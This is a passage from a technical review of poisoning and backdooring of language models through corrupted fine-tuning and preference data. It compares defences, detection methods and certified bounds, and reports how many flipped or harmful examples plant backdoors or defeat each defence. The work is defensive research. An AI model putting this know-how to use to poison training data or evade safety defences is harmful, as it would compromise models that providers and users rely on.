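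Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on the film-review task with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped at random. The estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of about 20% and then levelled off. When 40% of the labels were flipped, the default setting estimated 23.7%. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% were real flips, so it found a little over half of all the flipped pairs. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41.2%, but a user who doesn't know the true rate has no obvious way to pick that value.

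Detection was nearly perfect on a cleaned version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. That test may have been easy because GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, which probably stood out. On a multilingual chat dataset with 40% of the preference labels flipped, the gains were modest. GPT-4 preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model to the reference answers 63.1% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% of the time after DPO.

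On the original Anthropic data, with no added flips, the estimate was about 25%. Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method tested, so those pairs were clearly flawed. But in many of them, both answers gave information in response to a harmful request that a good model would have refused. Such pairs are bad training data even if their labels aren't flipped, so a provider shouldn't read the 25% as a rate of labelling errors.

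### Why targeted flips escape the guarantees

A second paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), compared several robust losses on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. It used a log-linear model and measured how far its choices were from those of the same model trained by DPO on clean data.

| Method | Random flips | Flips of the pairs with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a chosen target |
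|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Noise-corrected DPO, given the true flip rate (ε) of 30%, was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Both results follow from its correction, which estimates the true preference for *a* as (*q* − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where *q* is the share of labels on a question that favour *a*. If random flips have reduced a 90% preference to 66%, the correction restores it to 90%. But where an attacker has concentrated the flips and left *q* at 40%, the estimate is 25%, which is further from the truth. Where the attacker has flipped nothing and *q* is 90%, the estimate is an impossible 150%, so training pushes the preference up without limit.

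*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. It did almost as badly, possibly because a model that has started to fit the flipped labels has a high loss on the clean pairs, so those get less weight instead. Yang and colleagues didn't test Hölder-DPO, but it could fail in the same way, and its good results on random flips don't rule this out.

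Their own method needs only an upper limit K on the number of flips. It trims the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, whether or not they were flipped, and gives a bound on how far any K flips can move the weights. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than plain DPO. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model cut the distance to 0.118. Most of that gain came from the penalty, which cut the distance to 0.130 without trimming.

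At the low shares of flipped labels more likely in real data, the penalty did more harm than the attack. It moved the model by 0.069 even on clean data. In smaller runs on 6,000 of the Reddit pairs, with a different distance measure, targeted flips of 5% moved plain DPO by 0.015 and the penalised version by 0.030. Plain DPO's distance then rose steadily, to 0.035 at 10%, 0.076 at 20% and 0.110 at 30%, with no sign of a threshold.

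The error bound for noise-corrected DPO and Hölder-DPO's estimate of ε also assume that the model class is correct, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces people's true preferences. In the usual version, every answer has a single score, and the preference between two answers depends only on the difference in their scores. If two groups of annotators have different values, this assumption fails, and the smaller group's honest labels may look like flips. The bound on trimming doesn't need this assumption, because it measures the distance from a model trained by DPO on the clean labels, whether or not that model matches people's preferences. But it holds only for log-linear models whose weights stay within a bounded region during training, and it limits how far the weights move, which is weaker than a certificate that a particular answer stays safe. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound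 extends to neural networks, but with an error term that more data doesn't remove.

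## What defences do to the tolerated share

Robust preference losses limit how far a single flipped label can move the model. Most defences for supervised fine-tuning instead prepare the model before the customer's data arrive, change the training run, or repair the finished weights. Each kind of defence may lower the tolerance curve's starting point on clean data but leave it just as steep, shift the curve right so that the harm rate reaches the limit τ at a larger corrupted share, or flatten the curve so that it never reaches τ.

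Nearly all the tests mix openly harmful answers into data for an ordinary task, usually GSM8K maths problems, so they give little evidence of how well defences work against bad advice or planted triggers.

### Before the customer's data arrive

Vaccine, a method from 2024, trains the model to keep refusing when something disturbs its internal activations. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe the core of its objective as finding weights θ that minimise

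max L_align(θ, δ) over all δ in Δ,

where L_align is the alignment loss and Δ is a set of small changes to the activations. Each step finds the small change that damages the alignment most, then adjusts the weights so that the model still behaves well under it. Harmful fine-tuning also shifts the activations, so a model trained this way should survive a little of it. The training doesn't cover shifts larger than those in Δ.

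RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise, which should leave less information in them for later training to use. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that this barely reduced general ability, with Llama 2 7B Chat's MMLU score falling from 46% to 45%.

In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, a retitled version of their filtering paper, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with ordinary alignment on Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, up to half of them harmful.

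| Alignment method | Harm rate, 0% harmful | 10% | 30% | 50% | Maths accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% | 39.9% |
| Vaccine | 1.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 23.2% |
| RepNoise | 2.7% | 29.9% | 67.0% | 75.7% | 37.0% |

With τ at 50%, linear interpolation between the measured points gives a breakdown at about 26% harmful data for ordinary alignment. Vaccine raised this to about 43%, while RepNoise lowered it to about 21%. But the Vaccine model also learned much less maths, so some of its extra tolerance may come from learning less from every example, including the harmful ones.

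### Adding safety examples during fine-tuning

The simplest defence during training is to add harmful requests paired with refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 such examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained the original LLaMA 7B on the result. Adding a few hundred, or about 3%, made the model substantially safer without measurably reducing its general ability. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds. Safety examples phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful instructions.

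The 3% result from Bianchi and colleagues shows how few refusals it takes to teach a model to refuse when nothing in the fine-tuning file teaches the opposite. Their file had no corrupted examples, and the original LLaMA had no safety training to lose. The result therefore doesn't show that 3% is enough to protect any file, though people sometimes quote it as if it did.

Ham, Jang and colleagues tested the same idea against harmful data in their 2026 experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They added 100 safety examples to customer files of 1,000 examples. When 10% of the customer's examples were harmful, the harm rate fell from 75.2% to 19.6%. When 50% were harmful, it fell only from 80.7% to 66.3%. The two sets of examples probably push the model towards opposite responses to harmful requests. Refusals make up half of the training responses to those requests when 10% of the customer's examples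 are harmful, but only one in six when 50% are.

With openly harmful answers and matching refusals, this competition may also turn a limit on the number of harmful examples into a limit on their ratio to good ones. Without a defence, enlarging the file from 500 examples to 2,500 at a fixed 10% harmful share raised the harm rate. With safety examples, apparently added in proportion to the file, the same enlargement lowered the rate from 29.0% to 19.0%. However, a provider that doesn't know how many harmful examples a file contains can't easily choose the ratio. General refusals are also unlikely to do much against a trigger that none of them contains.

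### Staying near the aligned model

Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on customer data, with a penalty for moving the weights too far. The penalty is based on the assumption that a model close to the aligned weights stays safe. Lu and colleagues tested this by training a model on harmful examples under a tight limit on distance. Between steps 60 and 600, the harm rate rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the aligned weights fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Learning a harmless task normally moved the weights by more than 2. A limit loose enough for the model to learn the customer's task is therefore also loose enough for it to become unsafe.

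LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal features instead of its weights. Ham, Jang and colleagues found that LDIFS kept the harm rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct between 16% and 18% at every share of harmful data, including 100%. But on Qwen3 4B with 10% harmful data, the harm rate was 71.0% with LDIFS and 72.2% without it.

Another defence against emergent misalignment is to penalise changes in the model's output probabilities. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes this as promising but fragile, because the misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty.

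### A teacher that filters the data

Ham, Choi and colleagues propose starting from the base model, before any safety training, and teaching it safety and the customer's task together. A separately aligned model, the refusal teacher, filters the customer's file and supplies answer probabilities on safety examples for the new model to imitate.

The filter takes the difference between the teacher's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a direction that separates the two groups. It discards a customer's example if the prompt's activation points closely enough in that direction. With this filter, the harm rate stayed at or below 1.0% at every share tested, up to 50%. At a 10% share, the model solved 49.0% of the maths problems, compared with 39.9% for ordinary fine-tuning of the aligned model.

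The curve is flat, but most of the gain comes from things other than imitating the teacher. With 10% harmful data, training the base model on the customer's file plus an equal number of safety examples cut the harm rate to 2.0%. Imitation alone left it at 2.2%, and the filter alone brought it to 0.6%. At 50% harmful data, two sets of runs without the teacher gave 7.3% and 15.7%, so the filter matters more as the harmful share rises. The safety examples, the customer's harmful examples and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails, which probably helped lower the harm rates.

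### Making the model harmful for a while

The buffer-and-reinforce method of Ham, Jang and colleagues deliberately makes the model comply with harmful requests during fine-tuning. Before the service opens, the provider trains an adapter, the buffer, on 5,000 harmful pairs. The provider then attaches the buffer to the aligned model, freezes both, and trains a second adapter on the customer's file. After this training, the provider removes the buffer and keeps the customer's adapter.

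With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on a target token's output score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the buffer raises *p* from 1% to 90% on a harmful answer, the gradient's size falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The customer's adapter then learns little from that answer, but still learns about as much from the maths problems as before.

A third adapter strengthens refusals at the end. The provider trains it with the buffer attached, so it has to restore refusals in a model that would otherwise comply. If W_U is the customer's change to the weights and W_R the refusal change, the final weights are

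W_aligned + ½[W_U + (I − αQQᵀ)W_R],

where Q describes the directions that the customer's adapter uses. With α = 0.1, the formula removes a tenth of the refusal change in those directions, to protect the customer's task.

Tests of the separate parts suggest that the refusal adapter provides much of the safety. At a 10% harmful share, the buffer alone gave a harm rate of 18.0%, close to the model's 19.2% before any fine-tuning. A simple merge with the refusal adapter and no buffer gave 9.6%, and the full method gave 8.4%. Using both helped maths more than safety, with accuracy of 77.5% for the full method and 67.3% for the refusal adapter alone.

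The preparation took about half an hour on one A100 processor, and each customer's run took no longer than an undefended one. The provider has to guard the buffer carefully, because it is a ready-made tool for removing safety. The finished model is also still vulnerable to clever prompting. When another language model rewrote the harmful requests to get around refusals, 27.0% of the answers were harmful, compared with 68.4% without the defence.

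### Repairing the finished weights

Safe LoRA repairs a model after ordinary fine-tuning. It subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's to find the directions in which alignment moved them, then projects the customer's update onto those directions. If an update has a component of length one along these directions and a component of length two at right angles to them, the projection keeps the first and removes the second. The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is then 1/√5, or about 0.45. Safe LoRA replaces a layer's update with its projection only when this similarity is below a threshold, so it doesn't change layers whose updates already lie close to the alignment directions.

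Ham, Jang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6. Raising it to 0.7 lowered the harm rate at a 10% harmful share from 26.0% to 21.6% but cut maths accuracy from 72.8% to 69.3%. The loss of accuracy can be larger in other models. On Qwen3 4B, Safe LoRA reduced the harm rate from 72.2% to 14.2%, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 56.8%.

Antidote switches off a small part of the network that scores as important for harmful output. During fine-tuning, Panacea searches for a small change to the weights that makes harmful answers less likely, then adds it when fine-tuning ends. Neither method needs to know which of the customer's examples were harmful.

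### Comparing the curves

The table shows average harm rates over three runs for Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned by Ham, Jang and colleagues on 1,000 examples.

| Defence | 0% harmful | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% | Maths accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Safety examples | 7.9% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 74.0% | 69.4% |
| Lisa | 14.7% | 29.9% | 49.9% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
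| LDIFS | 16.6% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 17.6% | 74.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 53.2% | 73.3% |
| Antidote | 22.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 49.8% | 58.1% | 75.0% |
| Panacea | 19.9% | 36.2% | 47.4% | 52.5% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
| Buffer-and-reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 76.6% |

Every defence lowered the starting point. With τ at 50%, safety examples and Lisa also moved the breakdown point from below 10% harmful data to about 30%, and Panacea moved it to between 30% and 50%. Antidote breaks down just above 50%, and Safe LoRA somewhere between 50% and 100%. LDIFS and buffer-and-reinforce flattened the curve, so neither breaks down at this τ.

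A stricter limit of τ = 10% changes the ranking. Only buffer-and-reinforce then passes on any file that contains harmful data, and safety examples pass only on a clean file. Lisa and Safe LoRA, which perform quite differently at τ = 50%, both fail even on clean data.

Some repairs are also unreliable in ways that averages don't show. At a 30% harmful share, Antidote's results varied by about 20 percentage points either side of the mean and Panacea's by 18. Antidote also did worse on larger files. With the harmful share fixed at 10%, its harm rate rose from 27.4% for 500 examples to 56.7% for 2,500, while Safe LoRA's rose only from 21.7% to 27.6%.

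### When the settings change

The same defence can look strong in one paper and useless in another. The next table compares harm rates when 10% of the fine-tuning data is harmful. All results use GSM8K as the ordinary task and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Booster, another defence that acts before the data arrive, simulates a harmful training step and penalises any progress the step makes on harmful data.

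| Defence | Ham, Choi and colleagues | Ham, Jang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| Vaccine | 5.4% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| Booster | 5.9% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Lisa | 5.3% | 29.9% | 40.4% |

In the first column, the provider's and customer's harmful data came from the same dataset. In the second, they came from different datasets. Ham, Jang and colleagues blame this difference for the failure of Vaccine and Booster, which may have fitted the provider's data too closely. They tested those two defences on a different version of Llama 3 8B from the one in the "None" row, so the column doesn't show exactly how much either defence helped. For the third column, Lu and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the file, after which Booster's model was no safer than an undefended one.

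Lu and colleagues' own defence keeps the model's final internal state on a few harmful prompts close to its original value. It kept the harm rate between 5% and 7% on four tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. But they took those prompts from the same dataset as the attack and the test, so they haven't tested it under the change of source that seems to have made Vaccine fail.

Zloczower and colleagues tested longer training on four models, each protected by six different defences applied before release. They fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while the undefended one scored 0.528. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr 7B's score from exceeding 0.069, but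 that model was less capable to begin with.

Zloczower and colleagues also cite an earlier study, led by Xiangyu Qi, which found that changing the random seed, training program or dataset was enough to overturn the published conclusions about RepNoise and TAR. TAR is a defence that trains the model against simulated attacks.

These files were 100% harmful, so the results apply more to a malicious customer than to an honest one with a few bad examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found seven defences mostly unsuccessful against full-strength attacks, but it also tested a weaker attack closer to the honest case, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. Without a defence, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B both reached a harmfulness score of 0.56. With Booster's settings tuned against this attack, Qwen3 scored only 0.07, but Llama still scored 0.41. A defence that fails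 against a determined attacker may still help with a lightly contaminated file, though the gain depends heavily on the model. Even when tuned, Booster also lowered the general-knowledge score of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 8 percentage points.

### Filtering as arithmetic

A filter changes the file instead of the training, so its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose the firm with 100 corrupted examples among 10,000 uses a filter that catches 95% of corrupted examples and wrongly drops 2% of clean ones. The filter removes 95 corrupted examples and 198 clean ones. This leaves 5 corrupted examples in a file of 9,707, so the corrupted share falls from 1% to about 0.05%.

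Suppose the file holds 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them corrupted. The same filter leaves 50 corrupted examples among about 97,000. The share is again 0.05%, but 50 examples were about enough for a simple backdoor in several of the fine-tuning experiments. A provider that reports only the share after filtering would rate the two files equally safe.

If the filter misses a fraction *a* of corrupted examples and keeps a fraction *b* of clean ones, the share left after filtering is

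*a*ε/[*a*ε + *b*(1 − ε)].

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.98, filtering cuts the ratio of corrupted to clean examples by a factor of 19.6. If the model can tolerate a corrupted share of 1%, filtering first raises the tolerated share to about 16.5%. If it can tolerate a fixed count of 50 corrupted examples, the unfiltered file can contain 1,000, regardless of its size. That is 10% of a file of 10,000 examples and 1% of a file of 100,000. In both cases, filtering moves the curve right without changing its shape.

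Experiments with openly harmful data match this well. Ham, Choi and colleagues filtered the customer's data with a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 they had trained for the task. When half the data was harmful, filtering it before ordinary fine-tuning cut the harm rate from 71.3% to 1.5%. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, however, the harm rate was higher with the filter (46.5%) than without it (23.7%). Task performance also roughly doubled, so the runs may have differed in more than the filter.

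The false-alarm rate of the refusal teacher's own filter depended heavily on the data. The filter caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts in every task, but it wrongly flagged 2.3% of maths problems and 23% of the general instructions. At the 23% rate, the firm would lose nearly 2,300 good examples. Those losses probably wouldn't be random, because a filter is most likely to flag correct answers to sensitive questions, which best counteract the bad examples.

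Using a single catch rate also assumes the filter is equally good at catching every kind of corruption. If 95 of the firm's corrupted examples are openly abusive and 5 carry a trigger, a filter could reach 95% while missing all 5 with the trigger. Examples that each look harmless can still shift a model's behaviour together. A manual check also becomes less informative after filtering, since 100 random examples from the filtered file would include one of the remaining five only about 5% of the time.

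### Detecting contamination in the trained model

A provider can also look for signs of corrupted data in the finished model. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model's internal activations with those of the original. The method runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder splits the difference into features, and the method discards those that mainly reflect style. The size of what remains is the contamination score. Computing it requires no labelled harmful examples or generated text.

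Parekh tested the method on models trained on harmful medical advice mixed with good advice. Success was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 at every corrupted share from 1% to 20%. It was about 0.5 after fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens, so fine-tuning alone did not raise it.

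Detection was weaker in two cases. At a 5% share, AUROC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2 1.7B, whose scores varied far more even after clean training. It was 0.85 when Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model with a rank-4 adapter, which changes the activations less. The adapter result matters because many customers train adapters. Parekh's alarm threshold is two standard deviations above the average clean score. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, only about 29% of contaminated scores exceed that threshold at an AUROC of 0.85.

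False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 fine-tuning jobs used contaminated files, a detector with a 29% detection rate and a 2.5% false-alarm rate would flag about three contaminated jobs and about 25 clean ones.

The argument for inspecting a model's internals depends partly on Parekh's finding that tests of the model's answers detected nothing when the corrupted share was below 7.5%. But in a later experiment, a model trained at a 5% share had a harm rate of 70%, which Parekh reduced to 10% by suppressing 16 features. An ordinary test would surely detect a 70% harm rate, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless the prompts were very different.

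The method also needs a trusted copy of the original model and a clean fine-tune for comparison. A provider that hosts the base model has the trusted copy, but a customer's task may be nothing like the tasks in the clean runs used to set the threshold. Parekh's largest model had 2 billion parameters, and the method hasn't been shown to work on the larger models that providers usually sell.

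## Certified bounds on the number of corrupted examples

A certificate for an output holds against any corruption of up to *k* training examples, including kinds that nobody has tried. But the certified values of *k* are small, and the guarantee is narrower than it may sound.

### Partition and vote

Most certificates build on *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). This method splits the training set into S disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each, and returns the output that gets the most votes. Each example belongs to one shard, so adding or removing it changes one model and at most one vote.

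Suppose the winning output has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂. The worst thing a corrupted example can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *k* such changes the gap is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2*k*, so the winner is safe if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

If one output has 300 votes and the other has 120, the gap is 180 and the largest *k* is 89. A ninetieth change could bring both outputs to 210 votes, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

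The argument assumes that one corrupted example gives an attacker complete control of a shard's model. This assumption is very pessimistic, but because of it the proof doesn't depend on a theory of how neural networks learn.

Each example's shard must depend only on that example's content. Levine and Feizi assign shards with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the content into a number. If they filled the shards in file order, inserting one example at the top could push others across the boundaries and change every model. They also sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seeds, so the same shard always produces the same model.

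Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may enter another. The 300-to-120 vote is therefore safe against only 44 replacements. A firm that wants to know whether its corrupted examples changed the output can count removals instead, which gives a larger bound. Removing *m* corrupted examples from a file takes *m* changes, so if *k* is at least *m*, the output is the same as if the firm had deleted them all before training.

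On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs, they certified half against only nine. Digits are much easier to learn from a small shard than photographs are. When the attacker could change only the labels, each model could learn from all the photographs without their labels, and only the labels had to be split among the models. The CIFAR-10 certificate then rose to more than 300 flipped labels. A similar approach might help with preference data if a provider trusts the answers and doubts only the labels.

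### The ceiling on the certified share

If each shard holds *s* examples, a file of N examples gives S = N/*s* models. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most (S − 1)/2 changes, so the certified share *k*/N is always below 1/(2*s*). The table shows the best possible result for a file of 10,000 examples.

| Examples per shard | Shards | Highest *k* | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.04% |
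| 100 | 100 | 49 | 0.49% |
| 50 | 200 | 99 | 0.99% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 499 | 4.99% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4,999 | 49.99% |

The last row comes close to the median's breakdown point of one half, but a model trained on a single example is unlikely to be useful. Certifying 5% would require shards of ten examples each. The firm with 100 corrupted examples among 10,000 would need at least 201 shards whose models all agree, which leaves no more than about 49 examples per shard. It can get a certificate only if a model can learn to be a support assistant from that many examples.

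Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, propose a rule of thumb that the most shards a provider can use without losing accuracy is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples the task requires. They also found that training many networks need not take longer than training one. On 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But classifying the 50,000 test pictures took 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14.

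Later methods can certify larger bounds when the models' votes are split. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the training sets overlap in a fixed pattern. Run-off election adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading outputs. Neither method raises the maximum possible bound, because an attacker who controls half the models still controls the vote.

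### Why generated text needs a different certificate

Levine and Feizi's certificate is for models that choose from a short list of labels. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* why it doesn't carry over directly to text. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If corruption changes the third token, the models vote on the fourth based on a different text, so the original vote count for the fourth no longer applies. Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but models trained on different shards may rarely write exactly the same answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

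Most changes to a text are also harmless. Two answers about cleaning a worktop can start with different words and be equally safe, as long as neither recommends a mixture that gives off toxic gas. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that no corruption of *k* examples can change any of an output's tokens, from validity, which means that no such corruption can produce a specified harmful output.

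For a single token, the ordinary vote count already certifies stability. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce targeted partition aggregation, which works out the cheapest way to make one harmful token win:

1. Every shard's model votes for the next token. The algorithm sorts the tokens by votes and notes how many the harmful one already has.
2. It moves votes from the leading token to the harmful one until the leader is level with the second.
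3. It then takes votes from those two in turn until they are level with the third, and continues down the list in the same way.
4. It stops when the harmful token is ahead of all the others. The number of votes moved is the number of examples that an attacker would have to corrupt.

Suppose 20 models give 9, 6 and 4 votes to three harmless tokens and 1 to a harmful token. An attacker who changes three votes can bring the harmless tokens to 6, 6 and 4 and the harmful token to 4. Changing two more can bring the harmless tokens to 5, 5 and 4 and the harmful token to 6. The attacker needs five changes to make the harmful token win, so the certificate for validity is *k* = 4. The certificate for stability is only *k* = 1, because the two leading tokens are three votes apart and two changes can reverse their order.

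Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula would give 6 here instead of 5, because it returns the harmful token's final number of votes. That equals the number of changes only if the token started with no votes. If their code does the same, it overstates validity wherever the harmful token already had votes.

For longer answers, the models vote on a token, all continue from the winner, and vote again. The certificate for the whole passage is the smallest certificate at any position. For validity, this is stricter than necessary, because an attacker who wants a particular harmful sentence has to win the vote at every token, including the hardest. In a faster version, each model writes a phrase of several tokens, and the models vote on whole phrases. In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases had higher certificates than earlier ones, largely because the models converged on the same stock refusals.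 An ensemble that refused every request in the same words would have perfect certificates, much like the estimator that always returns 16.

### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment concerns agents that call external tools. They took 50,000 examples covering 150 tools, split them into 500 shards of 100, and trained a low-rank adapter for the small open model OLMo 2 1B on each shard. They then calculated how many examples an attacker would have to corrupt to replace the chosen call with any other valid one.

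The median certified bound was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. This is close to the maximum possible with shards of 100 examples, so the 500 models agreed almost completely on at least half of the test cases. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare it with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown. The certificate also applies to wrong calls. When the ensemble picks the wrong tool by a large margin, the certificate guarantees only that a few corrupted examples didn't cause the error.

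Training all 500 adapters took less than two hours on one processor, but running them one after another on a single processor increased the time for one answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Adapting only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples, or 0.33%.

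### Certified preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also certified models trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used 20 shards, so *k* can't exceed 9. For validity, they used the less safe answer in each pair as the harmful output. The table gives the percentage of test prompts with a certified first token.

| Model | Stability, *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 9 | Validity, *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 9 |
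|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

Certificates for longer passages were much weaker. At *k* = 5, the certified part of an answer averaged one or two tokens for stability and about 20 for validity. At *k* = 9, it averaged less than one token for stability and about nine for validity.

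These budgets are tiny shares of the data. Ghitu and Wicker don't state how many pairs they used. If they used the 42,500 harmlessness pairs from Rando and Tramèr's experiments, *k* = 1 is 0.002% of the data, *k* = 5 is 0.012% and *k* = 9 is 0.021%. With the full dataset, the shares would be smaller. Rando and Tramèr compromised a reward model by flipping 0.5% of the pairs, more than twenty times the highest certified share. A flipped label may also count as two changes, unless the rule that assigns pairs to shards ignores the label.

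A per-prompt certificate allows the attacker to corrupt different examples for each prompt. A real attacker has to use the same corrupted dataset for all prompts, so a certificate for a whole batch should be stronger. Ghitu and Wicker use an integer program to compute one for batches of 100 prompts. For Gemma at *k* = 9, this raises first-token validity from 26.2% to 95.5%.

That gain looks too large. Seven well-chosen changes broke validity on 34% of Gemma's prompts, so on those prompts no token had more than 14 of the 20 votes. If an attacker took over nine shards at random, a token with 14 votes would be left with at most eight votes about four times in five, and the harmful token would win with nine. Some fixed choice of nine shards must therefore break more than a quarter of all prompts. As printed, the program lets the attacker change only the shards that already vote for the harmful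 token, which is the reverse of what the proof describes. This may be the cause of the error. The per-prompt figures are safer to rely on.

Voting also helped against an attack that corrupted far more examples than any certificate covers. With 10% of the preference pairs corrupted, a trigger raised OLMo's mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and by 5.7 in the ensemble. Each of the ensemble's 20 models saw only a twentieth of the corrupted pairs, which should help if backdoors depend on the number of corrupted pairs. But each model also trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000, so part of the protection may come from the shorter training.

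Ghitu and Wicker's experiments don't really show that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO under their certificates, as they conclude. The supervised runs had 500 shards and the DPO runs had 20, and the tasks were different. The gap can disappear when each result is compared with the highest value possible for its number of shards. For OLMo, more than half of the prompts had a certified first token at *k* = 9, the highest value possible with 20 shards, and the median tool call was close to the highest value possible with 500. A fair test would apply both kinds of training to the same task with shards of the same size.

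### The lethal dose conjecture

The ceiling of 1/(2*s*) applies to one method, and another defence might exceed it. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defence can exceed it by more than a constant factor. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/*n* corrupted examples in a file of N.

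Intuitively, if a learner needs *n* examples and 1/*n* of the file is corrupted, the *n* examples it draws will include one corrupted example on average, so the set isn't guaranteed to be clean.

The conjecture has been proved for a few simple tasks. In one, the inputs fall into *c* obvious groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of *c* examples to be likely to see a given group. An attacker can swap the labels of that group and one other by altering about 2N/*c* of the N training examples. The result looks exactly like clean data from a task with those two labels reversed, so no learner can tell the difference. With 100 groups, corrupting about 2% of the data is enough.

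Partition and vote comes close to this limit. If shards of *n* examples are just large enough for the models to agree on the right output, the vote tolerates roughly N/(2*n*) changes. A better certificate therefore requires a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified number on CIFAR-10 by training on altered copies of the pictures, and tripled it on a dataset of traffic signs. For language models, a stronger starting model might have the same effect. If ten examples were enough to teach it the customer's task, shards of ten would raise the ceiling to 5%.

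The conjecture is compatible with the finding that a near-constant number of examples can plant a backdoor. It bounds what the best possible defence can achieve, whereas the backdoor experiments used ordinary training with no defence. The table compares the two, assuming that 50 examples are enough to plant a simple backdoor.

| File size | Enough for a simple backdoor under ordinary training | Highest certified *k* with shards of 100 |
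|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 49 (0.49%) |
| 100,000 | 50 (0.05%) | 499 (0.5%) |

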